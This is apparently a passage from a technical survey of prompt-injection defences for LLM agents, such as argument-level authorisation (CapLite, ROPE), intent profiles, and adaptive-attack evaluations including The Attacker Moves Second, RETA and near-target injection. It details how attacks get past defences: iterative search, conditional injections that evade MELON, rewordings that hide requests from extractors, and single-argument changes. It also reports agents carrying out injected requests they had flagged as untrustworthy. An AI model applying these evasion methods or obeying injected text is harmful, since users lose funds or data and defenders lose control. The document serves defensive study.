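An attacker may leave the tool unchanged and alter one argument. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment with the right tool and amount but a different recipient. A defender has to check the arguments separately from the tool to catch this.

The arguments of a tool call can't all follow the same rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but not the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that a single rule for the whole call either blocks this task or lets an injection redirect the email. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role and limits which sources may fill it. In a controlled test, removing the roles cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 40% without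 making the system more secure.

Assigning roles automatically is harder. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic process got 87.1% of the roles right and correctly identified a value's source 77.4% of the time. If it mistook a recipient for ordinary content, an attacker could choose the recipient.

### How CapLite authorises a write

CapLite uses fixed rules to sort arguments and requires the most sensitive values to come from the user. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) designed CapLite for small models that run an agent cheaply or on a local device. They call a tool a write tool if it changes something, for example by sending an email or making a payment. CapLite recognises write tools by verbs in their names and descriptions, and refuses to run any tool it can't classify.

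It then sorts each write tool's arguments into four classes. Free text, such as a subject line or message body, is payload. Dates and times are temporal, while true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list are control fields. Everything else, including recipients, accounts, amounts and file identifiers, is an authority field, so an unfamiliar argument gets the strictest treatment. A web address is an authority field even in a tool that only reads, because fetching an attacker's address can leak data.

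CapLite handles a request in four steps:

1. **Plan.** A model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It lists up to ten calls and leaves placeholders for values it needs to look up. No later step can add or reorder writes.
2. **Read.** The model looks up information with read-only tools. Its choice of lookups can depend on what it finds.
3. **Fill.** Code extracts candidate values from the results, and the model chooses among them. For authority and control fields, code first removes every candidate that isn't in the user's request. A model also writes any payload text.
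4. **Check.** Code checks each planned write just before it runs.

Let q be the user's request, G(q) the set of values stated in it, and C the values that the user has confirmed. A planned write with authority values v₁, …, vₖ may run only if

vᵢ ∈ G(q) ∪ C for every i from 1 to k.

G(q) contains the addresses, numbers, dates and quoted strings in the request, along with every run of up to eight consecutive tokens. The match must be exact apart from differences such as capitalisation and spacing, so a request that mentions 100 does not authorise a payment of 1.

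The table below applies these rules to two ways of asking for the same payment.

| Argument | Class | "Pay $500 to account 40071 for the March invoice" | "Pay the March invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Authority | In the request, so it passes | Found only in the invoice, so CapLite asks the user |
| Amount | Authority | In the request, so it passes | Found only in the invoice, so CapLite asks the user |
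| Subject | Payload | A model writes it, with no check against the request | Same |
| Date | Temporal | No check against the request | Same |

An attacker who edits the invoice can't change the account in the first payment. In the second, CapLite would ask the user to confirm the account number in the invoice, even if it is the attacker's. The user would then have to check it against a trusted record, and a user who approves every request would send the money to the attacker.

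In the earlier example of a supplier's email, the user asks only for a summary of invoices. A correct plan contains no writes, so the email cannot change the payee record. The finance director's supposed approval makes no difference because CapLite does not use authority claims.

### Security and utility on 15 models

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of which have 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. They compared it with four defences that also enforce rules in code but rely on the agent's model to write either those rules or the program that the code runs. The main attack presented the injected request as important instructions from the user. The table shows utility averaged over the models and the number of successful attacks in 13,935 attacked runs.

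| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | A policy on permitted tool calls | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 |
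| CaMeL | A program whose data an interpreter tracks | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | A plan whose authority values code checks | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

Small models often wrote bad rules. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but on one model its programs failed to run in 68% of cases. CapLite used the fewest tokens, at 17,100 per run, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent.

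The zero in the last row is expected, given CapLite's design. Xu and colleagues also checked the logs of 25,452 CapLite runs and found no write that broke the rules. Two further attacks targeted CapLite's design. In one, the injection told the agent to fetch an attacker's web address with a read-only tool, which failed in all 168 attempts. In the other, the attacker planted a record that matched the user's description of a file or event, which failed in all 104. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive tests are rare for defences that enforce rules in code.

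Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from planning before reading tool results. On eight of the models, 1,258 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without a defence, and 106 succeeded with the check removed but the rest of CapLite in place. When the check was kept but the planner could add writes after reading tool results, 53 succeeded. An injection could then add a harmful write using values that the user had mentioned for another purpose.

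With CapLite, the agent completed less than half as many clean tasks as it did without a defence. Xu and colleagues mostly blame the small models' planning. In 43% of the 1,046 failures on clean tasks, the plan lacked a necessary write or contained a wrong one. But some of the models that performed best without a defence lost more. Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate fell from 93.8% to 27.8%, and Qwen3.6-35B's from 90.7% to 42.3%. These models could do most of the tasks without CapLite, so much of the loss probably comes from having to choose every write before reading anything. The plan can't repeat a write for each item in a list the model hasn't read, or depend on what an email contains.

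Requests for confirmation were a small part of the problem. They were the main cause of 84 failures, and another 39 failed runs had both a request and a faulty plan. In total, about one in 12 of the 1,455 clean runs led to a request. Xu and colleagues never answered these requests and counted each such run as a failure. The undefended agent completed 41 of the 84 tasks, so answering the requests correctly might raise CapLite's utility by about three points. CapLite's zero attack success rate also assumes that the user never approves a request. A better planner would probably lead to more requests, because in many of the failed runs the planner included no writes, so nothing needed confirmation.

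### What can still go wrong in an approved call

CapLite guarantees that injected text can't add a write or direct one to a recipient, account or other authority value that the user neither stated nor confirmed. The model could still use the wrong stated value. For example, if a user writes "Pay invoice 200, but no more than $150", both numbers are in G(q). If the plan left the amount open, an injected record could lead the model to choose 200.

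The guarantee also depends on sorting the arguments correctly. Xu and colleagues compared CapLite's classes with a language model's labels for 79 arguments. Of the arguments the model labelled as authority, CapLite classed none as payload but 17 as temporal or control fields. Most of the 17 were dates and times, and one was a permission setting for a shared file. An injection can still change temporal values, such as the time of a meeting. The tools all came from AgentDojo, where names are fairly clear. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that a different system's automatic sorting missed 25.9% of the authority fields in a set of 150 arguments from six outside services.

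The check's largest omission is free text. If the user asks the agent to email a summary to a named colleague, the recipient passes the check, but an attacker may still influence the summary, for example by adding a claim that a supplier has new bank details. Ameur and colleagues' own system, IntentFlow, has the same weakness. In a synthetic test with the correct user intent supplied, it stopped all 134 attacks on authority fields but let through 24 of 32 on content fields, including every attack on email subjects, event descriptions and file contents.

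CapLite's guarantee also doesn't cover final answers. The goal of one AgentDojo injection is only to make the agent repeat a sentence in its reply, and in a published example CapLite's reply contained that sentence. Xu and colleagues exclude this goal from the attack success rate because it involves no tool call.

### Values that the user described but did not state

People often refer to a recipient by role, as in "send the summary to my manager". The agent must then look up the address, and even a trusted directory may supply the wrong one. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases where a trusted internal source supplied an incorrect value, such as the legal team's address instead of the manager's. A check based only on the source let all 50 through.

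Requiring the exact value to appear in the request stopped all 50 attacks but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Ameur and colleagues call this check "CaMeL-style", though it is a simplified version of CaMeL and closer to CapLite's rule. IntentFlow stopped every attack and completed every harmless task with a directory that links phrases such as "my manager" to approved addresses.

However, somebody has to maintain the directory. In a separate test on the web addresses that tools connect to, IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 harmless tasks. Asking the user about unresolved addresses raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

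*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for such questions by accepting values from certain authenticated sources. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model uses the user's request to decide where each sensitive value may come from. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, ROPE can accept a value from a message that the mail system has verified as Alice's. It can also accept values from protected records, such as the user's completed transactions. Code then checks that the proposed value appears in one of the permitted sources.

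On AgentDyn, where tasks often depend on information from third parties, ROPE reduced attack success against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of clean tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence and 18.3% with DRIFT. ROPE also did well against adaptive attacks, but like AgentWatcher, it may not stop an attacker who has taken over Alice's account.

### Extracting the permitted purpose from trusted documents

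A request can come from the user and still be outside the agent's job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts the agent's permitted purpose from three trusted sources, in order of priority: the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role and duties, and the developer's configuration, which lists the agent's instructions and tools. A lower-ranking source can add detail but can't permit something that a higher-ranking source forbids.

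A language model turns these documents into an Intent Profile with five fields. The entries below show what a profile for an invoice assistant might contain.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the accounts team process supplier invoices |
| Functions | Summarise invoices and prepare payments |
| Tools | Edit payee records only after the finance director confirms the change |
| Data | Use invoices and supplier records, but not personnel files |
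| Boundaries | Refer disputed payments to a person |

Suppose the developer's configuration allows the assistant to edit payee records freely, but company policy requires the director's confirmation. The profile should keep that requirement, because it gives a detector a trusted reason to check the supplier's claim of approval, which CapLite would ignore. The detector still needs the user's request, since changing a payee record may be part of the assistant's job even though this user asked only for a summary.

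Copty and colleagues measure whether these profiles help other models make decisions, but do not report how accurately the model extracts them. In one test, a classifier labelled 887 synthetic interactions as benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious. Its F1, averaged over the four classes, was 45% with the original documents and 79% with the profile. The largest gain was in recognising out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%.

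This is good evidence that the profiles contain useful information in a usable form, but it doesn't show that they are complete or correct. The same model, MAI-Thinking-1, extracted the profiles and decided which generated test cases to keep, so its interpretation of an agent's purpose may have influenced both. Two higher figures in the paper measure other things. Of 100 sampled test cases, 98% had correct labels, and a model that judged agents' responses was 95% accurate.

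AgentDojo is a more independent test because code determines whether each attack succeeded. Copty and colleagues gave a monitor the records of more than 10,000 finished runs. When the monitor also had the profile, it ranked a random successful attack above a random other run 94.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% when it had the agent's original configuration instead. AlignmentCheck, which compares the run with the user's request, did so 90.9% of the time. But at a fixed threshold, 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, compared with 75.9% of the profile-based monitor's. The profiles in this test also included rules about trusting tool outputs and tracing arguments to their sources, which may explain part of their advantage over the original configuration.

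Extraction runs once per agent and again only when the agent's configuration or policies change, so it is practical to use a large model or have a person review the result. But if the model leaves out the rule about the director's confirmation, the omission affects every later request until someone corrects the profile.

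## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence

Xu and colleagues chose all their attacks on CapLite in advance, as did the developers of most of the other systems described so far. Adaptive attacks have broken several defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and writes text to get past it. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the defended agent repeatedly and revises the text after each result. An attacker can do either without the other, and the strongest attackers do both.

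### The attack loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

1. **Propose.** Write one or more candidate texts.
2. **Score.** Run each candidate against the defended system and measure how close it came to working.
3. **Select.** Keep the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** Use the results to change how the next candidates are written, then start again.

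The scoring step is the hardest to design. If the attacker learns only that every candidate failed, the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore have a second model read the agent's output and rate the attacker's progress from 1 to 10. *AutoDojo* tests each candidate on several user tasks and counts how many it hijacks.

The attacker's access also matters. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see either the model's output probabilities or just its final output. The fraudulent supplier in the invoice example would see only whether any money arrived.

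Extra feedback helps the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the feedback can include the defence's explanations. An extraction record would be very useful to the attacker because it would show which request the detector had found. An operator should therefore avoid returning the record in an error message.

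### Why a fixed attack set says little about the worst case

Let s(x, D) be 1 if text x gets past defence D and makes the agent carry out the attacker's task, and 0 otherwise. A static test on a set of attacks S measures an average,

(1/|S|) Σ s(x, D) over all x in S,

but a determined attacker needs only one text that works, so the worst case is

max s(x, D) over every text x that the attacker could find.

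The average success rate across an attack's wordings can be close to zero even when one of them succeeds. An attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts still benefits from trying more wordings. If each new wording independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an automated attacker in coding tasks. Attack success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so a score based on one attempt would have badly understated the risk. If the attempts had been independent, with a 4.7% chance each, success would have reached 99% after a hundred, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.

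### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four kinds of attack and, for each defence, chose the ones they thought most likely to work.

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable and used them against only one defence. The standard method, GCG, needs about 256,000 queries to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens.
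- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model to write attacks. The model makes five attempts per session, seeing the response and score each time, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.
- **Search** has a model rewrite earlier candidates, guided by their scores. A database keeps candidates that are both strong and varied. The search could use up to 800 queries per case.
- **Human attacks** came from a contest with over 500 participants.

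The table gives the main result for each defence. The AgentDojo results come from 80 cases in its office, Slack and travel environments. The results for the other defences come from different tests, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to separate trusted and untrusted text | Search | 99% |
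| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model as SecAlign does, but for agents too | Search | 96% |
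| Protect AI | Classifies text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | Search | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a model still repeats a secret string | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares tool calls with and without the user's task | Search | 95% |

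Ten of the 12 defences had attack success rates of at least 90%, although most of their developers had reported rates near zero. For defences tested on several models, the table mostly shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON's figure is for Llama 3.3 70B, and MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of that model.

The choice of model made a large difference. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed "important instructions" attack, the success rate of the search attack, and the share of clean tasks completed.

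| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 / 74% | 0 / 75 / 72% |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 / 39% | 0 / 81 / 42% |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 / 72% | 0 / 75 / 77% |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 / 39% | 0 / 49 / 54% |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 / 59% | 0 / 56 / 61% |
| MELON | 0 / 89 / 58% | 0 / 71 / 66% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest example of a misleading static score. The fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, but the search succeeded in 75% of undefended cases. The search did not reach a 90% success rate against any of the detectors with this model, so the study's headline figure does not hold for every combination. The 81% success rate against Protect AI's detector is not directly comparable with the undefended 75%, because Nasr and colleagues excluded some attacker goals that the detector made impossible.

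PIGuard gave the most protection but nearly halved the number of clean tasks that Gemini completed. PromptGuard preserved utility but stopped almost no attacks. With Gemini, successful attacks took a median of 20 to 46 queries with a detector, up from 13 without one. These medians exclude cases where the attack search never succeeded, so they understate the average effort. The search received the detectors' verdicts and, where available, confidence scores, which many real attackers would not have.

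### DataSentinel and MELON

An attack on DataSentinel had to let the detecting model repeat its secret string while making the main model do a different task. Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and deciding whether it is spam. They rewarded the attacking model for progress on both the attack and the secret string.

At first the attacking model's attempts failed. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, then improved quickly. With the final attacks, the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The published example presented the attacker's task as the main one and kept the user's task as a supporting step, rather than asking the model to abandon it.

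MELON runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the untrusted text. The search reached 76% success against Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% when the attacker had MELON's paper and code. The attacker found that an injection could make its request conditional on the task, so that the call occurred only in the first run.

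None of the 12 defences fills in an extraction record. MELON comes closest because it records tool calls, but it has no field for goals or authority claims and does not check whether a call serves the user's task. The study's success rates are therefore not direct evidence about PromptSleuth, IntentGuard or CmdCompare, but its methods suggest which attacks to try. For example, CheckTool also looks for tool calls outside the user's task, so conditional requests are an obvious test for it.

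Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that plan before reading untrusted text, such as CaMeL, IPIGuard and the tool filter. Attacks on these defences would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen cases.

### The human contest

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, covering ten models and five defences. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was present.

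The search attack and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The human total partly reflects the number of attempts, since many people tried each scenario independently and the search had a single run. The fairest comparison is therefore with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

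On one pair of user and attacker tasks, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. On another pair, the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was higher with Protect AI (32.5%) than without it (12.8%). Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so these rates are rough. But they suggest that a defence can make attacks succeed much less often and still be beaten by a large group of attackers. According to the paper, people beat every challenge, yet several of its success rates are 0.0%. Both can be true only if those rates were rounded down.

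### RETA's static and adaptive results

He and colleagues ran a similar comparison before building their own defence, RETA. They tested seven defences: Spotlighting, Sandwiching, PromptGuard, PIGuard, DataSentinel, MELON and MetaSecAlign. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among five fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these highest rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

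The two figures are not directly comparable. The static rates cover 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40. They chose cases in which at least one fixed attack had already worked against the undefended model. The average rate would probably have been higher on those cases even if the attackers had not adapted.

The undefended model's highest attack success rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, although it had no defence to evade. A rise therefore doesn't by itself show that an attack evaded a defence. Comparing defended and undefended models on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. With PIGuard, every fixed attack succeeded less than 6% of the time on the full set. On the 40 cases, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time with PIGuard and 57.5% without it, a difference of three cases. This comparison supports the paper's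 conclusion about PIGuard better than the rise in the average does.

### Training an agent to reason from the user's task

He and colleagues argue that these defences fail because they judge the untrusted text. RETA starts from the user's task instead, and trains the agent to make two checks before each set of tool calls:

- identify anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect the agent from the user's task
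- confirm that the planned calls follow from the user's task alone, and not from instructions in the tool results.

The first check resembles extracting a request, and the second resembles comparing that request with the user's task. But the agent writes its reasoning as free text, and no separate software enforces its conclusion.

Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model learns to write injections that work against the undefended agent. In a pilot, the attacker was rewarded only for success and kept producing versions of two templates. Training an agent on these injections raised the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

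RETA therefore also rewards variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and a judge gives a score e from 1 to 5 for how well a dictionary of earlier strategies explains it. The reward for variety is

1 − (e − 1)/4,

so a strategy that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing and an unfamiliar one earns up to 1. The dictionary is rebuilt every 50 training steps to include new strategies that worked.

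In the second stage, the agent trains on the successful injections. It earns separate rewards for not doing the attacker's task, completing the user's task and making the two checks properly. The second reward discourages it from giving up whenever it sees something suspicious. Training used shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks from AgentDyn, and testing used AgentDojo's original four environments.

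Each cell below gives average attack success under six adaptive attacks, average utility under those attacks and utility on clean tasks.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 57.5 / 61.9% | 14.2 / 47.1 / 48.5% |
| PIGuard | 33.8 / 65.4 / 63.9% | 18.8 / 40.0 / 45.4% |
| MELON | 20.8 / 59.6 / 54.6% | 14.6 / 40.8 / 43.3% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5 / 69.2 / 64.9% | 5.0 / 47.9 / 46.4% |
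| RETA | 2.92 / 55.8 / 60.8% | 3.75 / 49.2 / 45.4% |

RETA had the lowest attack success on both models. On average, 7 out of 240 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 9 on Llama, compared with 30 and 12 for MetaSecAlign, so RETA's advantage is clear on Qwen but small on Llama. When there was no attack, RETA reduced the number of user tasks completed by one out of 97 on Qwen and three on Llama. But under adaptive attack, Qwen completed fewer user tasks with RETA than with any of the other defences. RETA also made Qwen's runs without an attack two to three times as long.

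An average over six attacks understates what one persistent attacker could achieve, because that attacker could try all six on the same case. The strongest attack, a genetic search with up to 200 queries per case, broke 3 of the 40 cases on Qwen. The six attacks succeeded seven times in total, so an attacker who tried them all would have broken between three and seven cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how many of the successes were on the same case.

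The attackers may also have known less than the threat model allows. He and colleagues gave the genetic search a description that covers only what the search can observe and does not mention RETA's two checks. In *PIPETTE*'s terms, the search was iterative-adaptive but not fully defence-adaptive. An attacker who knew about the second check could concentrate on making the injected action appear to follow from the user's request.

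Reasoning accounts for part of RETA's resistance to attack. In an earlier experiment with simpler training, adding the reasoning reduced the genetic search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%. The search succeeded 17.5% of the time against a version trained on the varied attacks without the reasoning or the combined rewards, compared with 7.5% against the full system.

Relying on an agent's own analysis is risky, as some of the remaining failures show. In some successful attacks, the agent wrote that the injected request was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. Code that blocked the call would have prevented this. In other runs, the agent rejected data that the user's task required, which would be a problem if, for example, the user asked it to pay the bill in a file.

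### Which fields survive rewording

He et al. describe six ways to reword an injection, four from attacks on existing defences and two from RETA's dictionary. None was tested on an extraction record. The table below lists what a good extractor could still recover, based on analysis rather than experiment.

| Rewording | What should survive | What the extractor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the request as an urgent alert that the workflow must process | The requested action; the alert itself, as an authority claim | The real goal, behind a stated one such as clearing a blocked account |
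| Turns the request into a noun phrase with no command | The recipient and the file; any claim that a team agreed | The requested action, because the text seems only to report a decision |
| Tells the agent to finish its usual safety checks first | The requested action | Little, if the record allows several actions |
| Tells a story in the first person, as if work were already under way | The recipient and the link | The requested action, which looks like a report; the true author |
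| Announces that the user's task is finished and starts a new one | The requested action | The user's task, if the detector takes it from the text |
| Labels the request as a task objective or to-do item | The requested action | The fact that the user did not set this objective |

The goal is the least reliable field, since an attacker can attach an innocent purpose to almost any action. CmdCompare's extraction step may return "none" when a text only gives information, so the noun-phrase and story rewordings seem most likely to get past it. The last two rewordings threaten the comparison more than the extraction. Recorded provenance should defeat both, as long as the detector takes the user's task from the user's session and never from a tool result.

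Specific values are the hardest thing for an attacker to leave out. An agent can't send a file to the attacker's address unless it gets that address from somewhere. The attacker could encode the address or split it between two documents, and an extractor might then miss it. The address would still appear in plain form in the final tool call, which is a reason to check the call as well as the text. The examples in He et al. of the first four rewordings use a placeholder for the attacker's task, so they don't show how clearly the finished text would state it. The examples of the last two state the task in full, including the account number or email address.

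### Adaptive tests of defences that enforce rules

Checks on tool calls have had fewer adaptive tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reviewed defences that enforce rules outside the model, including CaMeL and Progent. They warn in the abstract that every one of these defences had been validated only on static benchmarks, but in the body they say that most of the main results came from such benchmarks. They also note there that Progent's developers had already attacked the model that writes its policies. The developers reported attack success of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

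Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small test on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. Their attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the policy writer to permit it. Average attack success was 25.8% without a defence. With Progent, it was 4.2% under AgentDojo's standard attack and 2.6% under the new attack. Average utility under attack fell from 45.2% without Progent to about 26% with it.

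This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The new attack was one handwritten template that did not change in response to results. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so a low success rate may reflect a poor attack. No attack succeeded under any condition in one of the three environments, which lowers all the averages.

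*AutoDojo* has since run a broader test of defences, including Progent, CaMeL, ROPE and DRIFT. Its attacker revises each injection over six rounds, seeing only whether it succeeds and not knowing which defence is present. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these revisions raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, but the rate against Progent reached only 7.7%.

DRIFT's result is the most relevant to extraction, because DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AutoDojo* found that adaptive attacks generally worked better against rule-enforcing defences that used a model in this way. DRIFT still stopped most attacks, probably in large part because of its other restrictions, but it lowered clean utility by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini.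 CaMeL and ROPE track where values come from, so rewording alone should not defeat them if their policies are correct.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses a harsher test for such defences, in which the attacker has compromised the model itself. The rules then have to stop harmful calls without relying on the model's judgement.

### A fair test of an extractor

An attacker can target the extraction step, the comparison and the agent. The fraudulent supplier must either keep the account change out of the record or make it look like part of the user's task, and must still get the agent to change the account.

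Let a be the attacker's action, E(x) the actions extracted from text x, and u the user task. The attack succeeds if

the agent does a, and either a is not in E(x) or the comparison finds that u covers a.

Testing the parts separately can't show how often attacks succeed. Suppose half of an attacker's texts evade the extractor and half make the agent act. If the texts that evade the extractor are too vague to make the agent act, no attack succeeds. If the same texts do both, half succeed. The attacker's score therefore has to include all three parts together.

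*BASIS* (2026) tested a simpler detector against adaptive attacks, which minimised a score combining the model's distance from the attacker's chosen output with the detector's suspicion rating. Kang and colleagues' attacks on IntentGuard targeted its list of instructions and the agent together, but not its search for an instruction's source.

A useful report would also give the error rate of each part, so that developers know what to fix. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence based on extracting the user's intent, separately measures how much of the intent the extraction preserves and how well the defence works. Protection was better when extraction was more precise.

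Evaluations should report the query budget with every attack success rate, preferably as a curve from one query to several hundred. *PIPETTE* notes that iterative attacks can need hundreds of runs per task. Success rates also depend on the attacker's strength. In one comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that an existing attack program broke two, while its own attacker broke six with 25 queries each.

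An attack may also fail because the attacker scores zero on every attempt and so has nothing to learn from. *RAISED* (2026) reports that this happened to an automated attacker for most combinations of model and defence, and rightly does not count these runs as evidence of security. Testers can reduce this risk by first confirming that the attacker works against the undefended agent on the same cases.

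Testers should report utility on clean tasks and during attacks, and include tasks that depend on a third party's instructions, like those in AgentDyn. If the system asks the user to confirm doubtful actions, testers should also report how often it asks, as Narisetty and colleagues recommend, and include attacks written to persuade the user.

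## Injected requests that resemble the user's own task

Comparing an injected request with the user's task works best when the two have little in common. But an attacker who can guess what the user wants may ask for nearly the same thing. If the user wants an agent to pay an invoice, the attacker can ask it to pay the same invoice but for a slightly larger amount. The goal and the tool both match the user's task, so a detector can only catch the attack by checking the amount.

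*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this near-target injection. In its example, a user wants a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a 10 a.m. start. An ordinary injection in the notes would be an instruction to print something unrelated. A near-target injection would be a request for the same announcement with an 11 a.m. start, or for a correct announcement that also includes the organiser's private phone number.

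### Changing one detail of the next call

Let y be a correct outcome, a the outcome the attacker wants and d a measure of how much two outcomes differ. The attacker's outcome is near-target if

d(a, y) ≤ ε and a violates the requirements of the user's task.

Gong and colleagues had a language model write targets close to a correct outcome, then removed any that were acceptable alternatives. They did not calculate d or choose a value for ε.

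For agents, each injected request started from the correct next tool call in AgentDojo or AgentDyn. A model then changed one key argument, such as an amount, date or recipient, or substituted a similar tool that acts on the same objects. Changes to free text did not count. The injected instruction stated the change plainly, with no fake system message around it.

| | Banking task | GitHub task |
|---|---|---|
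| User's request | Schedule a recurring payment for the amount usually paid for Spotify | Star any of the user's repositories that have no stars |
| Correct next call | Schedule 50 for 1 April | Star the repository |
| Unrelated injection | Change the account password | Invite an outsider as a collaborator |
| Near-target, incorrect | Schedule 50 for 2 April | Star a different repository |
| Near-target, harmful | Schedule 51 for 1 April | Delete the repository first |

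The study also covered ten sets of language tasks, in which a model answers a question, summarises a document or completes code. It tested each of seven models with three injections of each type per case, all fixed in advance. Each cell below gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three succeeded, for unrelated, incorrect and harmful targets in that order.

| Model | Language tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
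|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 3.2 / 36.7 / 18.4% | 1.6 / 21.5 / 5.2% | 6.3 / 31.6 / 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 / 33.0 / 13.9% | 2.3 / 32.4 / 5.7% | 2.1 / 32.0 / 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 / 9.6 / 4.3% | 1.5 / 10.9 / 4.1% | 1.0 / 16.8 / 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 / 19.2 / 4.1% | 1.5 / 7.5 / 2.8% | 0.0 / 16.5 / 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 / 35.7 / 12.7% | 4.4 / 27.6 / 12.8% | 0.0 / 41.0 / 17.2% |
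| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 / 51.3 / 32.8% | 5.9 / 32.2 / 8.3% | 1.0 / 43.4 / 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 / 36.2 / 14.5% | 1.5 / 16.4 / 8.3% | 0.0 / 35.3 / 11.8% |

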